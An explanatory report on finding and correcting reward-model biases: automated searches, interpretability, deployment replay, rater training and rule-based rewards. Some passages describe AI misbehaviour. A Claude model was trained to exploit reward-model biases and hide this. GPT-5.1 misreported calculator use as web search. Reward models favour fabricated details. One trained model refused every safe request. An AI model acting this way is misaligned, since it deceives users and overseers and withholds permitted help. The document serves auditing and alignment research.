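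The review found mostly individual impressions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One user complained in September that its prose was denser and harder to read than earlier models' prose. A Chinese reviewer liked its fiction but found its popular science article repetitive. The same month, Xiaomi replaced its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro because it kept repeating identical tool calls, but kept the name. Anyone comparing a model's habits over time therefore has to record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

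Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how often any suspected tic appears and how often it appears without good reason. A mention of a goblin in an answer about a fantasy novel would raise only the first rate, while one in an explanation of a software bug would usually raise both.

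## Searching for biases nobody has named

OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins because a safety researcher happened to have seen a few and asked the team to include the word. A developer who doesn't want to rely on luck needs a method for finding possible biases as well as testing for them. The search can start with the reward model, before any policy has been trained on it, or with the finished policy.

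### Letting a language model guess

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to guess what a reward model likes and to test the guesses. Their target was Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for the assistant's opinion of politicians:

1. Several open models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model reads both and suggests features that high-scoring answers share. Its instructions don't mention bias, because it might then just list the well-known ones.
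2. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better. The search keeps the features that combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge.
4. A language model writes variations on the surviving features, and the search returns to step 2.

A feature $A$ counts as a bias if

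$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{with } A) - r(\text{without } A)\big] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

where $J(A)$ is how often the judge prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

Oddly, the reward model often gives a higher score to text with three spaces between words. The search found this by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, so a language model suggested spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the score ($R = -0.40$), and repeated words lowered it more (−0.76). But the next variation, extra spaces, raised it (+0.91), as did triple spaces (+0.41), although the judge almost never preferred them. A single round of guessing would have stopped at the spelling mistakes. Five rounds also did better overall than one round with the same number of candidates, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

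More worryingly, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official as evidence. The researchers therefore tested a broader feature, details that were specific and plausible but false, and found that they raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size implies that raters would choose the fabricated version about 93% of the time, but the judge chose it 16% of the time.

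Some biases appear only on certain topics. Turning an answer into a list raised the reward by an average of only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 for how-to questions. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss this bias.

### False leads and blind spots

Seventeen candidates passed a statistical check on fresh prompts and a manual review. Wang and colleagues then tested these on a third set of prompts with a stricter threshold, and ten passed. The seven that failed, about 40%, were false leads or at least unproven. Three were features, such as ending with "Hope this helps!", that the reward model favoured but the judge didn't clearly disfavour. The other four showed no clear effect on the reward.

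Some of the ten that passed aren't obvious errors. One is to suggest a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is distressing the user, and another is to add a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour. Many developers would want both, but they count as biases here because Claude marked them down.

The choice of judge also limits what the search can find, because a bias that the judge shares with the raters never shows up as a disagreement. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery more than people did, so a search using one of them would probably have missed a bias towards flattery.

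*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human choices instead. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model's preference differed from the human choice and the feature also passes a counterfactual test in both directions. This works well for finding mistakes that the reward model added to what raters taught it, but poorly for finding the raters' own biases. If raters favor long answers and the reward model learns this faithfully, its scores match their choices and the bias is filtered out. Finding such biases takes an outside standard, such as checked facts or expert opinion.

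To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model's scores. The search's first step often suggested the right feature, even when the planted effect was small compared with the noise. It did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal among the answers. The success rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials.

A bias in the reward model may also have little visible effect on the policy. A bonus of 0.41 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of triple spacing by about 60, according to the formula for the ideal policy. If the reference model uses triple spacing once in a million answers, the trained model uses it about 60 times in a million, which few users would notice. Invented details are a bigger danger because language models already produce them often.

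### Reading the reward model's internal features

This search needs only the reward model's inputs and scores. A developer with full access can also examine the numbers the model computes while reading an answer. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for an old reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, for each of six layers of the reward model. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features.

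The researchers took the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps and used a quick approximation to estimate how much each feature affected the score. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual change in the score. Finally, they wrote new answers to check their interpretations.

The model penalised web addresses and the phrase "I don't know", and rewarded politeness and conceding to the user. For example, a correct answer about the capital of France scored higher when "Thank you. No problem!" was added, and also when the assistant said that it was wrong and the user was right.

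Riggs and Brinkmann give no overall rate of false leads, but they describe several failures. Features for film titles and famous names seemed to matter, yet the researchers couldn't use them to raise the score of a new answer. Removing the features they found also usually left much of the reward difference unexplained.

One reader asked whether reading high-scoring answers and testing the obvious guesses would work as well. Riggs thought the features could do better, because they show when an edit has accidentally changed something else, but had not run the comparison. Later work gives some reason to take the question seriously. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders and found them less fruitful in early experiments, though they think the approach deserves more work.

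### Replaying old conversations

Searching a reward model for biases doesn't show what the policy will do, so developers also compare the policy with its predecessor. If they count words and formats in each model's answers to users, some of the differences may come from changes in what users request. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

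Comparing both models on the same conversations removes much of that variation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do this with deployment simulation, a successor to the "production evaluations" OpenAI described in December 2025. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and AI graders to count the known kinds. After release, they repeat the count on real conversations to check their forecasts.

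OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used a replay of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to predict rates of disallowed content. The predicted rates had a median error of 1.5-fold. In the 13 cases where the rate for a kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests. Those tests use deliberately difficult prompts, and their error rates don't represent average traffic, according to OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

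The audit would also have caught a habit that nobody had listed: GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. But OpenAI ran this audit only after the release, and catching one fairly common habit is limited evidence that the method can find new ones. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases of the same habit per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change.

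Replay also reduces the risk that a model will recognise a test and treat it differently. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for about 5% of both real and replayed conversations, and for about 99% or more of conventional tests.

OpenAI tracked disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as lying about tool use, but a developer could also search the same replies for verbal habits. Suppose the old model mentions goblins in 1 answer in 10,000 and the new one mentions them 175% more often, the increase OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1. In 100,000 replayed conversations, the counts would be about 10 and 27. Chance alone produces a gap that large in somewhat under 1% of comparisons, so a developer who counted 20,000 equally rare words would get over a hundred false alarms. In a million conversations, the counts would be about 100 and 275, a gap large enough to stand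 out even among 20,000 words.

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Each replay also produces only the next reply, so it can't show whether a user later grows tired of a phrase or regrets a purchase.

Outside researchers can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that estimates of misbehaviour based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

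### Blind tests with planted biases

It is hard to know how many biases a search has missed unless somebody planted them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. It also began to exploit the other five, so it had apparently learned a general habit of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

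Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as team 1 | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 70 |

Team 1's only active member entered a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found an autoencoder feature that led to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same sentence would also have found those documents. Team 3 began the model's answers with a phrase about things it should remember not to mention, and the model continued with references to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for.

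The teams also followed false leads. Two spent time on the model's tendency to treat 2025 as the current year, a harmless side effect of the invented documents. Others noticed that the model kept adding atomic numbers and population figures in brackets. These were planted habits, but the teams searched them for coded messages.

The test was unusually easy for teams with data access because documents in the training data described the biases. No such document describes real raters' preference for long answers, which appears only as a slight tendency across thousands of choices. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours in more than 70 hours of work, and its result is probably more relevant to outsiders looking for unknown habits.

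*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 models in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation and more than 50% with the best tools, which had another model generate many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders helped less. The agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right, so even a successful investigation could include nine wrong guesses.

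Flattery was among the easiest behaviours to find because it appeared in nearly every answer. The agent had more trouble with behaviours that depended on context, such as being enthusiastic only towards users who worked at Anthropic.

### Tracing the cause

A developer who finds a bias still has to work out where it came from, because the right repair depends on the source. For example, new guidelines for raters won't remove a preference that the reward model inherited from its base model, the language model it was trained from.

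Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such an inheritance in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with each other, models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual goals, such as "success".

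Different training data could have caused the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own on the same labels with the same settings, changing only the base model. With about 77,000 labeled pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Because the labels were identical, they can't explain the remaining gap. The two base models' word probabilities already differed in the same way, even in the versions trained only to continue text.

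More labels reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs from a second collection to overcome most of it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another pair of reward models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

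These experiments concern values expressed in single words, so they don't show how much of a length or flattery bias comes from the base model. The same approach, together with the reverse comparison of keeping the base model and changing the labels, could answer that question.

| Change only | Keep the same | If the bias changes, a cause is |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Prompts, answers, labels and settings | The base model |
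| The people choosing the winners | Prompts, answers, base model and settings | The raters |
| One reward used to train the policy | Starting model, prompts and other rewards | That reward |

Suppose a developer trains four reward models, using two base models and two sets of labels for the same answers, and measures how much extra reward each one gives to longer answers. The numbers are invented.

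| | Crowdworkers' labels | Experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model X | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Base model Y | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Changing the raters moves the bonus by 0.30, and changing the base model moves it by 0.10, so most of the difference comes from the raters. The 0.10 in the last cell could come from anything that all four reward models share. Experts may like long answers too, or both base models may have favored them from the start. Training another reward model on randomly assigned winners would help measure how much of the bonus exists without any rater's preference.

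Changing the whole dataset is a weaker test because it changes the prompts and answers as well as the labels. Christian and colleagues found similar results with two collections that differed in all three. Even a bias that comes from the labels may not come from people, since another reward model labelled most of the first version of Skywork. The earlier experiments that swapped labels or added biased pairs therefore don't prove that raters caused the bias in a particular product.

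Counting features in the labels takes less work than training new models, but is less conclusive. A reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's post found that in HH-RLHF's training data, 940 pairs had a web address only in the rejected answer and 199 had one only in the preferred answer. The reward model's lower scores for answers with web addresses therefore probably came from the labels. But the raters may have objected to invented links, or to something else in those answers. Showing them the same answer with and without a working link would help identify the reason.

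Retraining a policy without one of its rewards is the direct way to test whether that reward caused a habit, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model. Scoring the same answers with each reward separately, as OpenAI did for creature words, takes less. This shows which reward scores the habit higher, but not how much of the habit that reward caused.

Nobody has yet explained the preference for triple spaces. Raters are an unlikely source, since few people would choose text with triple spaces and few of the answers they compare are likely to contain them. Training a base model other than Llama 3.1 8B on the same labels would show whether the preference depends on the base model.

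## Rewriting guidelines and managing raters

When a developer traces a model's habit to its raters, the most direct repair is to change the raters' instructions and the way they work. OpenAI tried this between 2019 and 2020, after a model trained to write summaries had learned to copy text instead. It described its work in both years in enough detail to compare the two.

### A summariser that copied

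Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters at Scale AI chose the best of four summaries of each text. Their instructions defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. The instructions counted a summary as bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, but they didn't discourage copying from the text.

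| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trained model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Raters preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred the text's first three sentences to a human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Accurate summaries from the trained model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries from a model that imitated human-written ones | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

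Raters slightly preferred the first three sentences of a text to summaries from the model trained on 60,000 labels.

Copying is an easy way to be accurate, as the last two rows show. Models that paraphrased often swapped names or mixed up separate facts, and raters had instructions to penalise these errors. But this doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that check is quick.

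The 84% overstates how badly the raters judged, because the human-written summaries were also worse than one might expect. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) later examined 143 comparisons between human-written news summaries and the articles' first three sentences. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 human summaries left out a key point, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. News sites often write these "highlights" for readers who have already seen the headline.

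Comparing the raters with the researchers gives better evidence of a problem. On Reddit posts, two raters picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, a rater and a researcher 38% of the time, and two researchers 61% of the time. We would expect this pattern if raters shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use. However, the gap between 46% and 38% is only about one and a half standard errors. On another task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, raters agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with each other.

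OpenAI missed the problem partly because it collected labels continuously during training. By the time Scale AI identified a careless rater, some of that person's labels might already have shaped the reward model. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted raters also preferred copying, this check would have favoured freelancers who shared that preference.

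Scale AI's raters also judged the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because training rewards the model for exploiting any quirks in how these raters work. The researchers therefore published samples for readers to judge themselves.

Raters can also notice faults the developer has missed. In one run, a coding mistake reversed the reward, and because raters had been giving low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

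### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues trained their next models on Reddit posts only. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, which gave them time to check the labels, and they worked with the raters directly.

OpenAI's researchers first judged many pairs of summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and drafted instructions. New raters then did a paid trial, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. OpenAI paid by the hour, so raters didn't earn more by rushing.

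Before reading the post or comparing its two summaries, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposes ambiguities that someone who has read the post might resolve without noticing. About 10–20% of each rater's pairs came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to find disagreements and give feedback. Raters could discuss difficult cases in a chat room, during office hours or on video calls.

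Rating standards can drift as raters gain experience and new ones join. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between human-written summaries and a baseline model's summaries in most batches. The share of comparisons that each won stayed roughly constant.

The 2019 raters chose from four summaries and the 2020 raters from two, so the raw agreement rates aren't comparable. The figures in brackets are the same rates rescaled in the same way as kappa, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

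| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Between two raters | 46% (0.28) | 69% (0.37) |
| Between a rater and a researcher | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Between two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, but raters agreed with the researchers far more. The 2020 figures exclude pairs on which someone had no preference, which probably raises them a little, but not by enough to explain a rise from 0.17 to 0.54.

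The new raters also seem to have stopped rewarding simple copying. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly in their evaluations. Part of the change could come from better human summaries, because the researchers had removed very short ones, which were usually bad.

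It is harder to say how much the new raters did to stop the *model* from copying, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and began reinforcement learning from a model that already imitated human summaries. In 2019, starting from such a model had cut whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news, with the old instructions and the old raters. Those raters still preferred the model that copied more, 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. A better starting point can therefore suppress a behavior that raters still reward, but a developer who chose between the two models by win rate would have picked the one that copied more.

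Discarding the labels of raters who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

### The remaining preference for length

The 2020 model wrote longer summaries than people did, so Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much the extra length helped. They fitted a regression to the raters' choices, much like the one Arena later used for style control, but with length as the only style feature. Controlling for length lowered the largest model's win rate against human-written summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one of the same size trained only to imitate people.

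The raters weren't necessarily making a mistake. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, and conciseness came fifth, well below being a good representation of the post. A longer summary that covered more of the post could therefore be the right choice.

Stiennon and colleagues managed their raters carefully, but a length bias remained, and the reward model enlarged it. They had people improve existing summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model and a separate group of people each preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only about 63–66% of the time.

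### Rules for general assistants

Writing guidelines for a chatbot is harder because the chatbot has to handle every kind of request. OpenAI revised its instructions to InstructGPT's raters during the project, and changed the order of priorities between training and the final evaluation. The new order couldn't fix the model, because the reward model had already learned from labels that put helpfulness first.

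To address the problem of reusing raters, Ouyang and colleagues also asked people who had produced no training data to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. These new raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training raters did. Like the reward-model test on left-out raters, however, this comparison can't rule out habits that both groups share.

Google DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, had 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave each participant one rule, asked them to make the chatbot break it, and then asked whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. The researchers trained one reward model on the rule judgements and others on the preferences, and combined them when training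 Sparrow.

One study tested whether separate rules help by having raters judge the same conversations both by specific rules and by one general rule against harmful statements. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one, though higher agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy.

The specific rules also produced better training data. A model trained to apply each rule separately ranked a rule-breaking conversation above an acceptable one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to recognise violations in general. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

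Specific rules also directed people to problems they would otherwise overlook. Participants looking for harm in general rarely tried to get financial advice out of the chatbot, even though the instructions listed it as an example. But in at least 19 of 566 conversations, these participants found harms that none of the specific rules covered, so a developer also needs some raters to look for harm without a list of rules.

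Sparrow displayed the search results behind its factual claims, which made the claims easier for raters to check. This helps when hurried raters would otherwise judge accuracy by tone. Raters found that 78% of the answers given with evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence, although a source can be wrong.

When participants tried to make the finished Sparrow chatbot break a particular rule, it did so in only 8% of conversations. But on some tests, training made Sparrow rely more on stereotypes, even though one of its 23 rules banned them. On a set of ambiguous questions about people from different groups, its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always following them. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often. Raters judge one conversation at a time, so they can catch an offensive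 remark but can't see a slight lean across thousands of answers.

### From a hotline number to a reward formula

Even experienced raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters who ranked replies to users talking about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to underspecified instructions, and notes that fixing such a problem often means relabelling data or collecting more.

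Their alternative was to have a language model apply the rules directly. They split OpenAI's policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true. The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

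where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is usually the probability of proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Some of the $\phi_i$ combine several propositions into a category such as "ideal".

A hypothetical example shows how this could correct the hotline problem. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 0.8 to an answer with a US number and 0.5 to one that first asks where the user lives. The developer adds the proposition "gives a number for one country without knowing where the user is", with a weight of −1.5. If the grader assigns the proposition a probability of 0.9 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second, the totals become −0.55 and about 0.43, so the second answer scores higher.

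Mu and colleagues didn't have to choose the weights by hand. For each prompt, a model wrote an ideal answer, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one, so the correct ranking was largely known in advance. They then adjusted the weights to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

averaged over pairs of answers. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

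Researchers who knew the policy well then compared three models, without knowing which had written each answer.

| Safety training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, $2ab/(a+b)$, so a model needs to do well on both. The rules scored higher than human comparisons because the model trained on human comparisons refused about 15% of safe requests. But F1 gives needless refusals at least as much weight as unsafe answers, and the model with no safety training has a higher F1 than the one trained on human comparisons. On 790 unsafe requests from real ChatGPT users, the automated grader found unsafe content in 31% of answers from the model without safety training, 4% with the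 rules and 0.2% with human comparisons. A developer worried mainly about unsafe answers might still choose human comparisons.

The human comparisons had already needed one repair. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test set. OpenAI had asked raters to collect a varied set of answers to each request, but hadn't specified how often a safe request should come with a refusal marked as bad. Only a third of safe requests had one, and the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These safety labels made up 1% of the reward model's data, yet the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by inserting bad refusals from a list of about 50. The raters had chosen correctly but had seen too few of the comparisons that would have taught the model when not to refuse.

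### The repair loop

These projects suggest a general procedure:

1. Find the fault, and check that raters are causing it.
2. Write a rule that covers it, with examples on both sides of the line.
3. Calibrate the raters on pairs with known answers.
4. Relabel the comparisons that the rule affects.
5. Retrain the reward model and the policy.
6. Retest on new requests, with judges who didn't supply the labels.

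Suppose a developer applies this to the earlier example, in which a 55% preference for longer answers raised the average length from 200 words to 300.

The guidelines should tell raters to choose the answer that includes everything the user needs, including warnings. If both answers do, raters should choose the one with less unnecessary material. A rule to prefer the shorter answer would favour advice on cataract surgery that leaves out the signs of infection. The examples should include a 90-word answer that beats a padded 300-word one, and another 90-word answer that beats a 30-word one with a missing warning.

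The developer then tests the raters on 40 pairs of answers. The longer answer adds only padding in half of the pairs and something the user needs in the other half. The results below are invented.

| | Correct when the extra text is padding | Correct when the extra text is needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| After reading the rule | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| After more examples of needed detail | 70% | 88% | 79% |

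The first version of the rule led raters to reject useful warnings, but a developer who looked only at the overall score would have been satisfied with it.

In ordinary pairs with the same useful content, these raters now pick the longer answer 48% of the time. The effect on the model depends on how many of the old labels the developer replaces. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the formula from the earlier example, the results are:

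| Share of labels that follow the new rule | Longer answer chosen | Average length after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 300 words |
| One fifth | 53.6% | 272 words |
| Half | 51.5% | 230 words |
| All | 48.0% | 160 words |

Adding a modest number of new labels leaves most of the problem in place. Replacing all the old labels makes answers shorter than they were before training, because a two-point bias toward shorter answers noticeably shifts the model. Real training won't follow the formula this closely, but a developer should expect to need more than one round of corrections.

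Retesting is also difficult. Raters who have learned the rule will probably favour the shorter answers, and raters who haven't may favour the longer ones out of habit, so neither group's win rate is good evidence of whether users are better off. For medical advice, it would be more useful to have doctors check for missing warnings and to ask patients what they understood.

### Costs, old labels and new habits

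Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours of raters' time and a lot of the researchers' own. Relabelling 100,000 comparisons at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or 1,500 hours if the length rule matters for only 30% of the pairs and only those are relabelled. A developer can also adjust the data or the reward statistically, which takes less time but requires a feature that the developer can measure.

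Labels go out of date when the guidelines change, and people may not discover this until after training. Mu and colleagues had a reward model trained on old safety data that made the language model refuse too much, and adding rule-based rewards improved this without any relabelling. Changing a proposition in the rules affects every answer at once, but someone still has to check that the grader applies it properly. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

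This approach works best when a rule is easy to state. A grader can easily check whether an essay contains slang, but what makes an essay good is much harder to break down into rules. Mu and colleagues suggest using explicit rules for the easy parts and human comparisons for the rest. Raters' shared tastes would still influence the parts that are hard to define, such as tone and how much detail is enough.

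New rules can also create new habits. The copying in 2019 may have been one, since OpenAI had told raters to penalise invented information and copying is the safest way to avoid inventing anything. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had asked raters to reward humility about what the model knows. Raters may have rewarded hedging even when the answer was clear. The length rule could lead to dense, clipped prose that has everything the user needs but is tiring to read.

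Calibration also shifts control over the labels from the raters to whoever writes the answer key. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, which is reasonable for Reddit posts. They warned that this approach probably wouldn't be appropriate for tasks on which people disagree about what the model should do, and recommended hiring raters from the groups that the model will affect. A developer that trains its raters to prefer short answers may raise agreement while removing the evidence that many users want long ones.

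### OpenAI drops much of its style guidance

Developers don't always respond to such problems by writing more rules. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section called "Use appropriate style", which gave default guidance on formatting and delivery, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a revision organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision removed much of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

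OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. This makes sense for style, since the right length depends on the person and the question, and a fixed rule can become a habit that the model repeats where it doesn't fit. But a general value helps raters less with close choices. A rater could cite "care" to justify either of the earlier answers about swimming. Glaese and colleagues' results suggest that raters would agree less under broad guidance.

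The Model Spec isn't a manual for raters, so OpenAI may still give them detailed style rules. It is also too early to measure the effect of the change. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods.

Examples matter more when there are fewer rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Easy examples would weaken rater training too. In the invented length test, raters could have learned from a padded 300-word answer that shorter is better, and only the pairs with a missing warning showed that they had taken this too far.

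## Correcting the data and the reward after collection

Relabelling is slow, so developers often keep the raters' choices and correct for a bias afterwards. They can change which comparisons they train on, adjust the reward model's scores, or change how the policy learns. Most of these repairs make answers shorter, but it is harder to tell whether they make answers better. Correcting one habit can also bring out another.

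### Rebalancing, filtering and relabelling

The most direct repair for length bias is to drop comparisons until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. This can leave the reward model little to learn from. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward model did barely better than guessing.

DeepSeek used a looser form of balancing for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs, with chosen and rejected answers of comparable length across the dataset as a whole. Another DeepSeek model, V3, labelled the pairs, so the balancing guarded against an AI judge's bias toward longer answers rather than a human rater's. DeepSeek averaged four judgements of each pair and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.

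Equal average lengths can hide a strong bias toward longer answers. Suppose the chosen answer is 20 words longer than the rejected one in nine pairs and 180 words shorter in the tenth. The averages are then equal, but the longer answer wins nine times out of ten. A developer should therefore also count how often the longer answer wins.

Filtering data for another purpose can reintroduce a length bias. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) tested a filter that keeps the pairs a DPO-trained model finds hardest to tell apart. Applied to Skywork's data, the filter selected answers that were much longer than average. The paper presents this as an advantage because longer answers may carry more information for training, but a developer who had already balanced the data for length would have to check it again after filtering.

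Relabelling with an AI judge has a similar risk. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained with the crude rule of always choosing the larger model's answer. Relabelling is safer when it targets a specific mistake, as when Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on unsafe Arena answers.

Making answers shorter can also reduce performance. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that the chosen answer in its unfiltered preference data was often the longer one. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's answers much shorter but lowered some of its scores. The developers accepted the lower scores because concise answers were more usable, and they report that shorter answers could also help the reinforcement learning that followed.

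### Subtracting the length trend

ODIN, a method from 2024, builds the correction into the reward model. The model has two outputs, called heads, which share everything else:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y)$$

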